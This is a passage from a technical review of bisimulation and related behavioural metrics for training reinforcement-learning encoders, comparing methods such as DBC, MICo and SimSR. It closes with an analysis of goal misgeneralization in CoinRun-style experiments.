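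A large distance does not imply a large difference in value. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, describes two states with equal value but different best actions. In driving terms, one road is blocked on the left and another on the right. Steering to the open side gives a reward of 1 at every step, and steering to the blocked side gives 0. Both roads have a value of 10, but their distance is 1 because each action gives different rewards on the two roads.

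Castro calls this pessimism, because the metric compares all actions, including those that no sensible agent would take. A variant called lax bisimulation can match steering right on one road with steering left on the other, which reduces the distance to zero. But if an encoder merged the two roads, the policy could not tell which way to steer, so the encoder needs the larger distance. Pessimism is less helpful if a dry and a damp road differ only when the car swerves at full speed. Castro suggests pessimism suits guarantees of safe behaviour but is too restrictive for many practical problems.

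The metric can also be extended to compare a simulated street with a real one. In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) define a distance between states of two different decision processes. They use it to derive tighter bounds for transferring a policy between the processes than the standard metric gives.

### Following a single policy

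Exact distances take a lot of computation. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) estimate in *MICo* that the number of operations grows in practice with the fifth power of the number of states, multiplied by the number of actions. With 1,000 states, that is on the order of $10^{15}$ operations per action. Even a camera with 100 black-or-white pixels could produce about $10^{30}$ different images.

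Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, found a faster exact method for computing the distance by treating the calculation as planning under worst-case uncertainty. The method still requires a full list of states and their transition probabilities, so researchers working with images train networks to approximate a simpler distance.

One simplification is to compare only what the agent would actually do. Castro's policy-dependent metric averages rewards and next states over the actions of a policy $\pi$:

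$$d^{\pi}(s,t) = (1-c)\,\big|r^{\pi}(s) - r^{\pi}(t)\big| + c\, W\big(P^{\pi}(s), P^{\pi}(t); d^{\pi}\big)$$

Defining the distance for a single policy $\pi$ removes the maximum over actions, which is hard to compute when an action can be any steering angle. It also removes the pessimism, because actions the policy never takes don't affect the distance. The distance bounds differences in the policy's value $V^{\pi}$, just as the original metric bounds differences in optimal value. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) applies this version to language-model agents, since two states can look very different and still lead to similar rewards.

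However, the distance now depends on the policy's mistakes. Suppose the car drives on in sunshine but brakes and stays put on snow. It earns 1 at every step on the sunny road and 0 on the snowy road, so $d^{\pi}(\text{A},\text{B}) = 1$, even though the same actions would have the same results on both. An encoder trained to match this distance would preserve the difference in appearance that caused the policy's mistake.

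The opposite error is also possible. If the policy always brakes, the car gets no reward and stays put in both A and D, so $d^{\pi}(\text{A},\text{D}) = 0$. This metric then treats the open road and the road just before the wall as identical, because the policy never takes the action that would distinguish them. The original metric would still give a distance of 0.9.

Luo and colleagues prove that the policy-dependent metric ignores irrelevant detail if the policy does too. But even an optimal policy can depend on irrelevant detail when two actions are equally good. Suppose the left branch of a fork gives a reward of 0.9 at once and 0 at the next step, while the right branch gives 0 and then 1, after which the branches rejoin. With a discount factor of 0.9, the branches are worth the same, so an optimal policy could go left in sunshine and right in snow. The metric would then place the sunny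 and snowy views of the fork $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$ apart, although the weather is irrelevant to the task.

### Pairing futures at random

The policy-dependent metric still requires the cheapest way to match two sets of next states. Castro, Kastner and colleagues avoid this search with a distance they call MICo, short for "matching under independent couplings". It draws a next state from each distribution independently and uses the average distance between them. On the same scale as above, the formula is

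$$u^{\pi}(s,t) = (1-c)\,\big|r^{\pi}(s) - r^{\pi}(t)\big| + c\; \mathbb{E}\big[u^{\pi}(s', t')\big]$$

where $s'$ and $t'$ are the two independent draws. The work now grows with the fourth power of the number of states and does not depend on the number of actions.

MICo is also much easier to learn from experience. Its formula has the same form as the one for a policy's value, except that each "state" is a pair of states and the "reward" is the difference between their rewards. An agent can take one recorded step from each of two states, add the weighted difference in reward to its current estimate for the next pair, and move its estimate for the first pair slightly towards the sum. If rewards depend only on the state and the agent keeps updating every pair with suitably shrinking step sizes, the estimates converge to the true distances. Estimates of the original metric from samples, by contrast,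 are generally biased.

The drawback is that a state can have a nonzero distance from itself. In an example adapted to driving from Castro and colleagues, a road gives a reward of 1 and then either continues or ends, with equal probability. Two copies of this road have the same distribution of futures. The Wasserstein distance between them is zero because it matches continuing with continuing and ending with ending. With independent draws, one trip continues and the other ends in half of the pairs, so the distance is positive. With $c = 0.9$, the road's distance is 0.182 from the end of the trip and 0.106 from itself.

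A sunny and a snowy view of this road would therefore also be 0.106 apart, even if the policy acted the same way in both. Castro and colleagues correct for this by subtracting half of each state's self-distance from the distance between the two states. The two views are then at distance zero again if the policy ignores the weather.

But after the subtraction, the distance is no longer guaranteed to bound differences in $V^{\pi}$. The uncorrected MICo distance always bounds them, and here the bound is exact, because the road is worth 1.82 and $0.1 \times 1.82 = 0.182$. The corrected distance between the road and the end of the trip is only 0.129. Castro and colleagues found that the corrected distance still exceeded the difference in value on average in randomly generated decision problems, but it can understate the difference for individual pairs of states.

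Pavse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations*, prove a weaker bound for a closely related distance. The difference in value is at most the distance plus a constant that comes from the independent draws, so a distance of zero doesn't guarantee equal values. The constant disappears if next states are certain or follow a bell-shaped distribution, but traffic rarely meets either condition.

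### Coarser and finer definitions

Bisimulation is one of several ways to define when two situations have the same consequences. Each row of the table gives a definition, two situations that it treats as equivalent, and another definition that distinguishes them.

| Alike if they have the same | Merges, for example | Separated by |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | A road blocked on the left and a road blocked on the right | Best action |
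| Best action | A clear road and an icy one, if driving on is best on both | Optimal value |
| Optimal value for each action | A reward of 0.9 now and 0 next, and a reward of 0 now and 1 next | Bisimulation |
| Reward sequences for every fixed plan | An obstacle that falls before the car picks a lane, and one that falls after | Optimal value |
| Bisimulation group | The sunny road and the snowy road | Successor states |
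| Successor states | A safe arrival and a crash, if both end the trip | Bisimulation |

Grouping situations by their best action is enough for a driver who only has to act in the present scene, but it is too coarse for planning ahead. If a car's representation merged a clear route and an icy one because both have the same best action, the car would have no reason to prefer the clear one. Comparing situations by the optimal value of each action solves this. Li and Yang's planner-centred measure of perception errors is only slightly coarser, because it keeps the differences in utility between actions but not their level. Bisimulation is finer than either, since it also separates situations that deliver the same total reward at different times, which matters if the discount factor might change.

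The example of the falling obstacle shows why bisimulation compares probabilities of reaching groups of states and not just sequences of rewards. Suppose an obstacle lands in one of two lanes at random. A car that commits to a lane in advance gets through half the time whether the obstacle lands before or after the car reaches the fork, so every fixed plan has the same results in both situations. But a car that waits to see where the obstacle lands can always get through if it lands before the car reaches the fork, and only half the time if it lands afterward. Luo and colleagues therefore describe bisimulation as a refinement of both equal reward sequences and equal optimal value.

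Comparing successor states leaves rewards out altogether. The successor representation describes a state by how often the agent can expect to visit every other state from there, with later visits discounted:

$$N^{\pi}(s,u) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, p^{\pi}_k(s,u)$$

where $p^{\pi}_k(s,u)$ is the probability that an agent that starts in $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ is in state $u$ after $k$ steps.

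With a discount factor of 0.9, the sunny road has 10 discounted visits to itself and none to the snowy road, and the reverse is true for the snowy road. The two roads share no visits by this measure, although they are equivalent under bisimulation. By contrast, a crash and a safe arrival that both end the trip differ only in the count for the current state.

Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, study an alternative to the successor representation called the default representation, which weights each path between two states by the exponential of the total reward along it. They compared the two in grid worlds where most steps gave a reward of −1 but some tiles gave −20. The main patterns in the successor representation reflected how many steps apart places were, while those in the default representation also showed where the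 low-reward tiles were. Unlike bisimulation, the default representation still describes a state by the particular states that follow it, so it keeps a sunny road and a snowy road separate if neither leads to the other.

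## Training encoders on consequences, and what it achieves

An agent with a camera cannot calculate an exact behavioural metric, because it has only a record of what it saw, what it did, what reward it received and what it saw next. Researchers use these records to train encoders whose distances approximate the metric. They hope the encoders will drop details that do not affect reward, such as clouds, without anyone listing them in advance.

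### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), in 2020. The agent learns while it acts, and it stores the observation, action, reward and next observation from each step in a replay buffer. Training then repeats the following:

1. Draw a batch of stored steps and shuffle a copy of it, so that each step gets a random partner.
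2. Encode the two observations in each pair as representations $x_i$ and $x_j$.
3. Calculate the difference between the two recorded rewards.
4. Use a learned transition model to predict the next representation after each recorded action, and measure the distance between the two predictions.
5. Adjust the encoder so that the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$ moves towards the reward difference plus the discounted distance between the predictions.

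The loss for one pair is

$$J = \Big( \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat{P}(\bar{x}_i, a_i),\, \hat{P}(\bar{x}_j, a_j)\big) \Big)^2$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. The bars mean that training treats those representations as fixed, so it changes the distance and not the target. The transition model $\hat{P}$ outputs a bell-shaped distribution, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number in the next representation. For such distributions, $W_2$, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, is simply $\sqrt{\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma_i - \sigma_j \rVert^2}$, which avoids the search for the cheapest way to move probability.

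Suppose the encoder places a sunny road and a snowy road 3 apart. Both steps earned a reward of 1, and their predicted next representations are 0.5 apart. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, so training pulls the two roads together. Now suppose the encoder places the sunny road and the road just before a wall 2 apart, but their predicted next representations are 6 apart. The target is then $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, so training pushes these two scenes apart, although they look alike and earned the same reward.

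DBC trains its encoder with two other losses, one that improves the agent's value estimates and one that improves the transition model's predictions. A good result for DBC is therefore not necessarily due to the distance.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues also prove a bound on the harm from imperfect distances. If every learned distance is within $L$ of the true one, the resulting error in optimal value is at most

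$$\frac{2L}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}$$

plus a term for how coarsely one groups similar states. With $\gamma = c = 0.9$ and $L = 0.01$, the bound is 2, on a scale where a perfect drive is worth 10. With both constants at 0.99 it is 200 on a scale of 100, which guarantees nothing. Yet the metric needs a $c$ close to 1 to separate scenes well before a crash.

### Moving backgrounds and a simulated highway

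The original tests used simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as a two-legged walker. On plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally did best. When coloured dots drifted behind the robot, performance began to decline for every method except DBC. With natural videos as backgrounds, DBC did substantially better than the others. It also worked on video backgrounds after training only with the dots.

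Zhang, McAllister and colleagues then froze an encoder trained on walking and successfully used it to teach the robot to stand and to run. They point out that the same encoder would not help a robot pick up objects. The reward for walking does not depend on objects, so the encoder would ignore them.

They also tested DBC on a highway in the CARLA simulator, with 20 other vehicles and a 300-degree view from five cameras. The table compares it with two methods without an explicit distance. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the encoder only through its estimates of value. DeepMDP, from 2019, also trains the encoder to predict the reward and, through a self-prediction loss, its own representation of the next state.

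| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes (%) | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Average distance (metres) | 123 | 107 | 179 |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |

DBC's final reward was 46.8 percent above that of the next best method, although each method had only three training runs. Encoders that learned by reconstruction or contrastive training did poorly. But DBC's crashes were about 37 percent more intense than DeepMDP's, and the reward penalised collisions only lightly. Each metre of progress earned 1 point, while each newton-second of impact in a collision subtracted 0.0001 points. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a wall at 14 metres per second and stops dead, the penalty is about 2 points, equal to 2 metres of progress. The crash also prevents further progress, so even an encoder that matched these consequences perfectly would treat a collision mainly as a delay.

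### How learned distances go wrong

If rewards are rare, the encoder may give almost every observation the same representation, which researchers call representation collapse. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, explain this with a bound that they credit to Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong. For a policy $\pi$, no distance can exceed

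$$\frac{c_R}{1 - c_T} \max_{s,t} \big| r^{\pi}(s) - r^{\pi}(t) \big|$$

where $c_R$ and $c_T$ are the weights on the reward difference and on the distance between next states. With $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = 0.9$, rewards that differ by at most 0.01 put every pair of states within 0.1 of each other.

Suppose a car gets a reward only when it enters a parking bay, and it has not yet entered one. All the stored rewards are zero, so the only exact solution puts every scene at distance zero from every other. Training approaches this solution gradually, because each target is only $\gamma$ times the predicted distance between the next representations. The objective is meant to remove irrelevant detail, but here it also removes the difference between an empty bay and a brick wall, which is extreme over-invariance.

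Errors in the transition model can also build up, because each target includes a distance between predictions. If the model overestimates that distance by a constant $e$, the learned distance converges to a value that is too high by $\gamma e / (1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 at each step grows to 0.99.

Luo and colleagues point out another problem with DBC. It approximates the metric for the agent's current policy, but it uses rewards from a replay buffer that older policies filled. If the car used to brake whenever it saw snow, the buffer still holds low rewards for snowy roads after the car has learned to drive on them. Training on those rewards keeps the encodings of sunny and snowy roads apart because of braking that the car no longer does.

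### Repairing the metric

Later methods changed how they compare next states, which other losses they use and how they control the size of the representations. The table follows Luo and colleagues' account of the published code. All five methods also train the encoder through value estimates.

| Method | What it compares | Other losses | Built-in normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | Predicted bell-shaped distributions | Reward prediction, self-prediction | None |
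| DBC-normed | Predicted next representations | Reward prediction, self-prediction | Limits the size of representations |
| MICo | Recorded next observations | None | None |
| RAP | Predicted bell-shaped distributions | Reward prediction, self-prediction | None |
| SimSR | Samples from a transition model | Self-prediction | Rescales each representation to length 1 |

SimSR measures the angle between two representations, so an observation is always at distance zero from itself, whereas the original MICo definition allows a nonzero self-distance. RAP removes the variance of rewards from its reward term, partly to counter collapse, but Liang and colleagues still consider such methods unstable.

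Liang and colleagues instead replace the recorded reward with a random draw from a learned reward predictor. They set a minimum spread for these draws and prove that this keeps the expected distances above zero even where every true reward is zero. However, random draws also separate two views of the same state, so a positive distance alone doesn't show that the encoder has learned about consequences. Once the agent has found some reward, the predictor's training target, which is the total reward over several steps, may provide a more useful signal.

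Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the single-policy metric compares only average rewards. Suppose an agent picks at random between two actions in each of two states, and in each state one action gives 0 and the other gives 1. Both states average 0.5, so the reward term is zero even if different actions earn the reward. They use the average difference between individual rewards instead:

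$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(s),\, b \sim \pi(t)} \big| r(s,a) - r(t,b) \big|$$

This gives 0.5 in the example, but comparing one of these states with itself also gives 0.5, as with MICo's independent draws. Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoid much of this problem in training by encoding each state together with its action. Two views of the same road under the same action then have no reward gap, even if the weather differs.

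The method also learns the weight $c$ on the future instead of fixing it, adjusting $c$ to reduce the mismatch between the target and current distances. This favours a weight that is easy to fit, which may be too small for a faraway wall to affect the distances.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues added the revised metric to MICo and SimSR and tested both on nine robot tasks with ordinary backgrounds. In a task where an arm must reach a small target, MICo's score rose from 307 to 963 and SimSR's from 95 to 857. DrQ-v2, the same learning algorithm without any metric, scored 572. Before the revision, each metric method did worse than DrQ-v2 on seven of the nine tasks. Afterwards, MICo beat it on eight and SimSR on all nine. Each metric method had only three training runs. The results show faster learning, but the tests contained no distracting backgrounds, so they don't show whether the revision improves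 filtering of irrelevant detail.

### Consequences without rewards

*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) avoids depending on rewards by leaving them out of the distance. It does this for a world model, a network that predicts the result of an action. It builds on DINO-WM, which predicts the next set of frozen DINOv2 features instead of the next image. To plan, DINO-WM searches for actions whose predicted features are close to those of a goal image.

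Toso and colleagues call backgrounds and lighting "slow features". A background that stays the same is very easy to predict, so a model can reduce its prediction loss by representing the background in detail. They added a small encoder that compresses each of the 196 patches of the image from 384 numbers to 32, and trained it with the loss

$$\Big( \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert - \gamma \, \lVert T(x_i, a_i) - T(x_j, a_j) \rVert \Big)^2$$

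where $T$ predicts the next representation. Without a reward term, the encoder could satisfy this loss perfectly by giving every image the same representation. To prevent this, Toso and colleagues require the representations to keep a minimum spread. The usual version of this requirement applies to every direction, and variation in the background can satisfy it. They found that the background dominated the direction with the most variance, so they dropped the requirement for that direction and kept it for the others.

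The experiments then changed the background colours or added moving dots at test time. In a maze task, DINO-WM succeeded in 80 percent of trials on the original background and lost 21.5 percent of that success on average when the background changed. Training it on varied backgrounds reduced the loss to 7.8 percent. JEPA-Bisim succeeded in 78 percent of trials on the original background and in about one more trial out of 50 on the changed ones. In a harder task, pushing a T-shaped block after training on little data, JEPA-Bisim succeeded in 36 percent of trials on the original background, compared with 48 percent for DINO-WM. On the changed backgrounds, JEPA-Bisim averaged about 33 percent and DINO-WM 25 percent.

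These gains come only partly from the distance. The pretrained features also mattered a great deal, as they did for the driving planners. When Toso and colleagues trained the whole visual encoder from scratch with the same method, its success in the maze fell by 29.4 percent. The spread requirement mattered too. With the usual version, the encoder still separated identical maze positions when their backgrounds differed, even after 50 passes through the data. The separation shrank with the modified version.

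Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, replaced the reward with a measure of what the agent can control. They first trained an encoder $\psi$ to identify which action led from one observation to the next. Right in front of a wall, a push forward moves the agent nowhere, so $\psi$ has to represent the wall. A second encoder then learned the distance

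$$d(s,t) = (1-c)\, \lVert \psi(s) - \psi(t) \rVert_1 + c \; \mathbb{E}_a \big[ W_1\big(P(s,a), P(t,a)\big) \big]$$

which extends the wall's influence to positions several steps away. The method can learn from completely random actions, and it made later learning more efficient in several navigation tasks, including one in scans of real buildings. It suits a robot that has to avoid walls, but a car's steering and brakes work the same way at a red light as at a green one. An encoder trained only on what the car can control would have little reason to keep the two apart.

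### Five metrics and two baselines

Most of these methods reported better scores than their predecessors, but they combined several losses and used few kinds of background. Luo and colleagues compared the five methods in the table above with SAC and DeepMDP in 370 combinations of task and noise:

- 200 used 20 robot tasks in which the agent received the robot's exact state plus up to 128 irrelevant random numbers.
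- 30 mixed the state and the noise together, so that no single input was purely one or the other.
- 84 used camera images in 14 tasks, with a plain background, a still photograph or a video (each in grey or colour), or random pixels.
- 56 tested the agents on photographs or videos that they had not seen in training.

They ran each combination 12 times on tasks without images and 5 times on tasks with images. SimSR did best on most tasks without images, and RAP did best on most tasks with images. SAC and DeepMDP also performed strongly in both groups, and DBC was consistently the worst.

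This reverses DBC's original results, but the two studies only partly contradict each other. On the highway, DBC's largest advantage was over reconstruction and contrastive training, and Luo and colleagues tested neither. DBC can outperform methods that try to represent the whole image and still do worse than simpler methods that learn from reward. Luo and colleagues also used settings that other researchers had tuned for images, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage on the tasks without images.

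The results also depended on the type of noise. Earlier studies relied heavily on grey videos, but for SAC and DeepMDP these were barely harder than a plain background. Random pixels were the hardest background. When Luo and colleagues mixed the state with the noise, every method performed worse as the noise grew, though DeepMDP and SimSR declined relatively little.

One of the largest improvements came from layer normalization, which shifts and rescales the numbers in each representation so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows average rewards, out of 1,000, over six of the tasks without images.

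| Method | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

With normalization added, DeepMDP went from second worst to level with SimSR, which already rescales its representations. Without this change, SimSR's advantage would have seemed to come from its distance measure, when it came largely from normalization. Removing layer normalization from the image encoders made every method substantially worse. Normalization probably helps partly because representations of a fixed size cannot all shrink towards zero.

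SimSR also depended on its self-prediction loss. When Luo and colleagues removed that loss and kept the distance, performance fell sharply.

### Measuring what the encoder ignores

An agent's reward is an indirect measure of its encoder, because a good policy can ignore irrelevant numbers that the encoder has kept. Luo and colleagues therefore introduced the denoising factor:

$$\text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg} - \text{Pos}}{\text{Neg} + \text{Pos}}$$

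Pos is the average distance between the representations of two observations with the same relevant state but different noise. Neg is the average distance between the representations of two random observations. If changing the background moves a representation by 0.2 on average, and random pairs are 1.0 apart, the factor is (1.0 − 0.2) / (1.0 + 0.2), or 0.67. The factor is 1 for an encoder that ignores the noise and about 0 for one that responds only to the noise.

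The denoising factor detects over-sensitivity but can miss over-invariance. An encoder that recorded only a car's speed would score a perfect 1, because the background never changes the speed and random pairs usually have different speeds. But it would represent a road and a wall identically whenever the car approached them at the same speed.

The score also depends on which observations the policy collects, so Luo and colleagues designed a test in which the data did not depend on the method. A SAC agent with its own encoder collected all the data, and a second encoder learned from that data without influencing the agent's behaviour. They could then train the second encoder with one loss at a time.

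Distance losses alone filtered out some of the noise, but self-prediction alone filtered out more. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction helped only a little, and adding a distance loss generally did not help. Layer normalization greatly improved the encoders trained by self-prediction and slightly improved those trained on distances. MICo's score stayed low, as expected from its nonzero self-distances.

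Luo and colleagues ran this test on the six tasks without images, where the noise was drawn independently at every step. These conditions favour self-prediction. Unpredictable noise in a representation makes its next value harder to predict, so the loss falls when the encoder drops the noise. But a cloudy sky or a snowy verge looks almost the same from one frame to the next, so an encoder can keep it with little increase in loss.

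### Backgrounds the agent has never seen

An encoder might filter out the backgrounds it trained on but not new ones. When Luo and colleagues replaced the photograph behind the robot with an unfamiliar one, every method performed poorly. Each agent had trained with a single photograph, so its data contained no two observations with the same robot position but different backgrounds. The exact metric would treat two such observations as identical, but an encoder cannot learn this from data with only one background.

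The methods generalized better when the training and test backgrounds were different videos, because a video shows the robot against many backgrounds. New colour videos reduced performance much more than new grey ones. Even SAC, which has no distance loss, lost little performance on new grey videos, so a good score on this popular grey-video test is weak evidence for the metric. SAC and DeepMDP also remained competitive on unfamiliar backgrounds. Luo and colleagues add that some earlier papers showed colour backgrounds in their illustrations but used grey ones in their experiments.

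### Noise that persists

In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) tested DBC's code on persistent noise. The agent moved through a two-dimensional maze and received its position along with five irrelevant random numbers. They measured how much the representation varied with the position and with the noise.

DBC largely ignored noise that changed independently at each step, but its representation became much more sensitive to noise when each value depended on the one before. The transition model had learned to predict this noise, so two observations with the same position but different noise led to different predictions. The encoder's training target included the distance between those predictions, so the encoder learned to represent the two observations differently.

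If the calculations were exact, repeated updates would shrink this error to zero, because the two observations lead to the same rewards. The noise may have remained in the encoding because DBC also trains the encoder on the transition model's loss, and persistent noise is easy to predict.

A second experiment changed the reward. At first the reward depended on both coordinates of the agent's position, and the encoder kept both. When it depended only on the horizontal coordinate, the encoder became much less sensitive to the vertical one. Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that these encoders mainly keep the features the reward depends on. The metric is meant to work this way, but it means that a driving encoder trained only for lane-keeping could lose the colour of the traffic lights.

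Bastankhah and colleagues favour training based on empowerment, a measure of how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. The agent practises a range of skills while a network learns to infer which skill it used from where it started and where it ended up. Irrelevant noise doesn't help the network infer the skill, even when the noise persists. In three environments with persistent noise, the representations varied roughly a thousand times more, or greater, with relevant features than with noise. A new policy trained on the frozen representations performed much better than one trained on the raw, noisy input.

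Bastankhah and colleagues acknowledge limits to their comparison. They aimed to expose the assumptions behind each method, not to rank the methods by performance, and they note that bisimulation may do as well or better when its assumptions hold. Their proof that empowerment keeps every feature relevant to control requires those features to change predictably and the agent to observe the full state. Neither condition holds for an agent that sees traffic through a camera.

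### What the explicit distance adds

For noise that changes at every step, Luo and colleagues' isolated test shows fairly clearly that most of the gain is due to learning from consequences in general, through value estimates and self-prediction. Layer normalization makes the gain much larger. An explicit distance takes about as much computing time as self-prediction and adds little when self-prediction is already used.

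Persistent details such as weather are a harder case, because prediction losses do not require an encoder to discard anything. An encoder that copied its whole input would still allow accurate predictions of the reward and of its own next output. The exact metric, however, requires observations with the same consequences to have the same representation. Training on an explicit distance could therefore, in principle, remove persistent details that self-prediction leaves in.

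The evidence that a distance helps with persistent detail in practice is mixed. DBC has an explicit distance and still kept persistent noise. JEPA-Bisim coped well with changed backgrounds, but it also changed the size and spread of the representations. MICo did particularly well with colour videos in Luo and colleagues' tests. Videos are fairly predictable from frame to frame, and MICo uses neither self-prediction nor a transition model. Its result therefore fits the idea that a distance can help with persistent detail if no transition model carries that detail into the target, but MICo's encoder also learned from value estimates. A more direct test would repeat the isolated comparison with noise that persists from one step to the next.

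## When the training signal cannot tell two goals apart

An encoder trained on consequences can learn only from those that occur in training. If two goals earn the same rewards in every training situation, an agent can learn either one, and its designers may not find out which until they use it somewhere new. In a well-known example, a game-playing agent was trained with a coin at the end of each level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still skilfully reached the end but usually ignored the coin.

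### The coin that never moved

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin, which also ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

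An agent that only runs to the right will touch some coins by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same training got the coin in 59.1 percent of test levels, while a program that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.5 percent. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

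Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for goal misgeneralization. The agent must earn little reward in the new situation, and its path $\tau$ must be more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of simple devices, which apply fixed rules without a goal:

$$\sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) > \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $R$ ranges over possible goals, $d$ over possible devices, and $\eta$ gives their prior probabilities. In a small grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99 percent probability of coming from an agent. The probability was about 7 percent for a path from a policy that had memorized one route and otherwise moved at random. The calculation requires too much computation for most realistic environments.

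"Reach the wall" and "move right" also coincide in training. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so its policy behaved as though the goal was to move right. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates value, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, which fits the goal of reaching the wall. Across 950 images, a coin's presence made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate.

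The critic's insensitivity to the coin matters for consequence-based training because a critic learns by predicting future reward. In training, the wall predicted the reward as well as the coin did, so the critic could be accurate without using the coin. The encoder may still have kept information about the coin, because later layers can leave encoded information unused.

### Two encoders that fit the same data

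A simplified CoinRun shows why a different loss would not solve the problem. Suppose a level is a row of cells, the agent moves one cell left or right at each step, and reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. One encoder, $\phi_{\text{coin}}$, records how many cells the coin is to the right of the agent. Another, $\phi_{\text{end}}$, records how many cells away the end of the row is. In training the coin is always in the last cell, so for every training observation $o$,

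$$\phi_{\text{coin}}(o) = \phi_{\text{end}}(o)$$

Any loss that depends only on representations, actions and rewards must therefore have the same value for both encoders. Such losses include those for value estimation, reward prediction and self-prediction, as well as losses that compare pairs of steps, such as the one in Deep Bisimulation for Control. Adding more levels of the same kind, however many, would not distinguish the encoders either.

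Now consider two situations in which the agent is one cell from the end. The second never occurs in training.

| | Coin at the end | Coin one cell behind the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi_{\text{coin}}$ | 1 | −1 |
| $\phi_{\text{end}}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for moving right | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for moving left | 0 | 1 |

The exact bisimulation metric separates them. If the agent moves right, the first episode ends with a reward of 1, while in the second the agent earns nothing and is two moves from the coin. With $c = 0.9$, an ended episode is 0.1 away from a state one move from the coin, and $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ away from a state two moves from it. The distance between the two situations is therefore

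$$d = 0.1 \times |1 - 0| + 0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.181$$

Moving left gives the same figure, but the distance between the two situations under $\phi_{\text{end}}$ is zero. The metric is correct if we can calculate it using the intended reward and the situations the agent will meet. The training data do not include the second situation, so we cannot check any learned approximation against that situation.

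Other criteria for a good representation also fail to distinguish the two encoders. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) aims for a representation with all the information needed to predict the current reward and the next representation, and both encoders meet this standard on the training levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about goals. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training but diverge sharply elsewhere. A training process that could return any capable agent that is optimal on the training data might then return one that pursues the wrong goal.

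The proof shows only that this outcome is possible. Which goal an agent learns depends on what is easier to learn with its network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that use simpler features or provide feedback more often. A distance loss could change which goal is easier to learn, but that change could favour either the coin or the wall.

Even if an encoder keeps information about both the coin and the end of the level, the policy can still head for the end. But training on a few levels with moved coins could then correct the policy without changing the encoder.

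Even a little variation in training can help agents learn the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels, agents missed it much less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. In a maze where agents had to find a piece of cheese, however, they continued to rely on its usual location until the cheese varied over quite a large area.

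Some methods that seem to solve the problem with a new algorithm also use new evidence. The agent in *CoinRun* that went back for a missed coin had continued to learn on levels where the coin had been moved. It received no rewards there, but it could still learn from those levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Convergence*, trained two agents together and rewarded them for choosing similar actions. On Procgen, the method made agents less sensitive to changes in appearance. In their illustrative example, one agent has only seen coins on the right against red backgrounds and on the left against cyan ones. A second agent has seen both positions against both backgrounds, so agreeing with it discourages the first from relying on colour. But this correction comes from the second agent's data. If both agents had only seen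 coins at the end of the level, agreeing would not teach either to look for a coin elsewhere.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

Training can fail to separate two visual features of an object, just as it can fail to separate the object from its location. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, which suggests that it had learned to follow colour.

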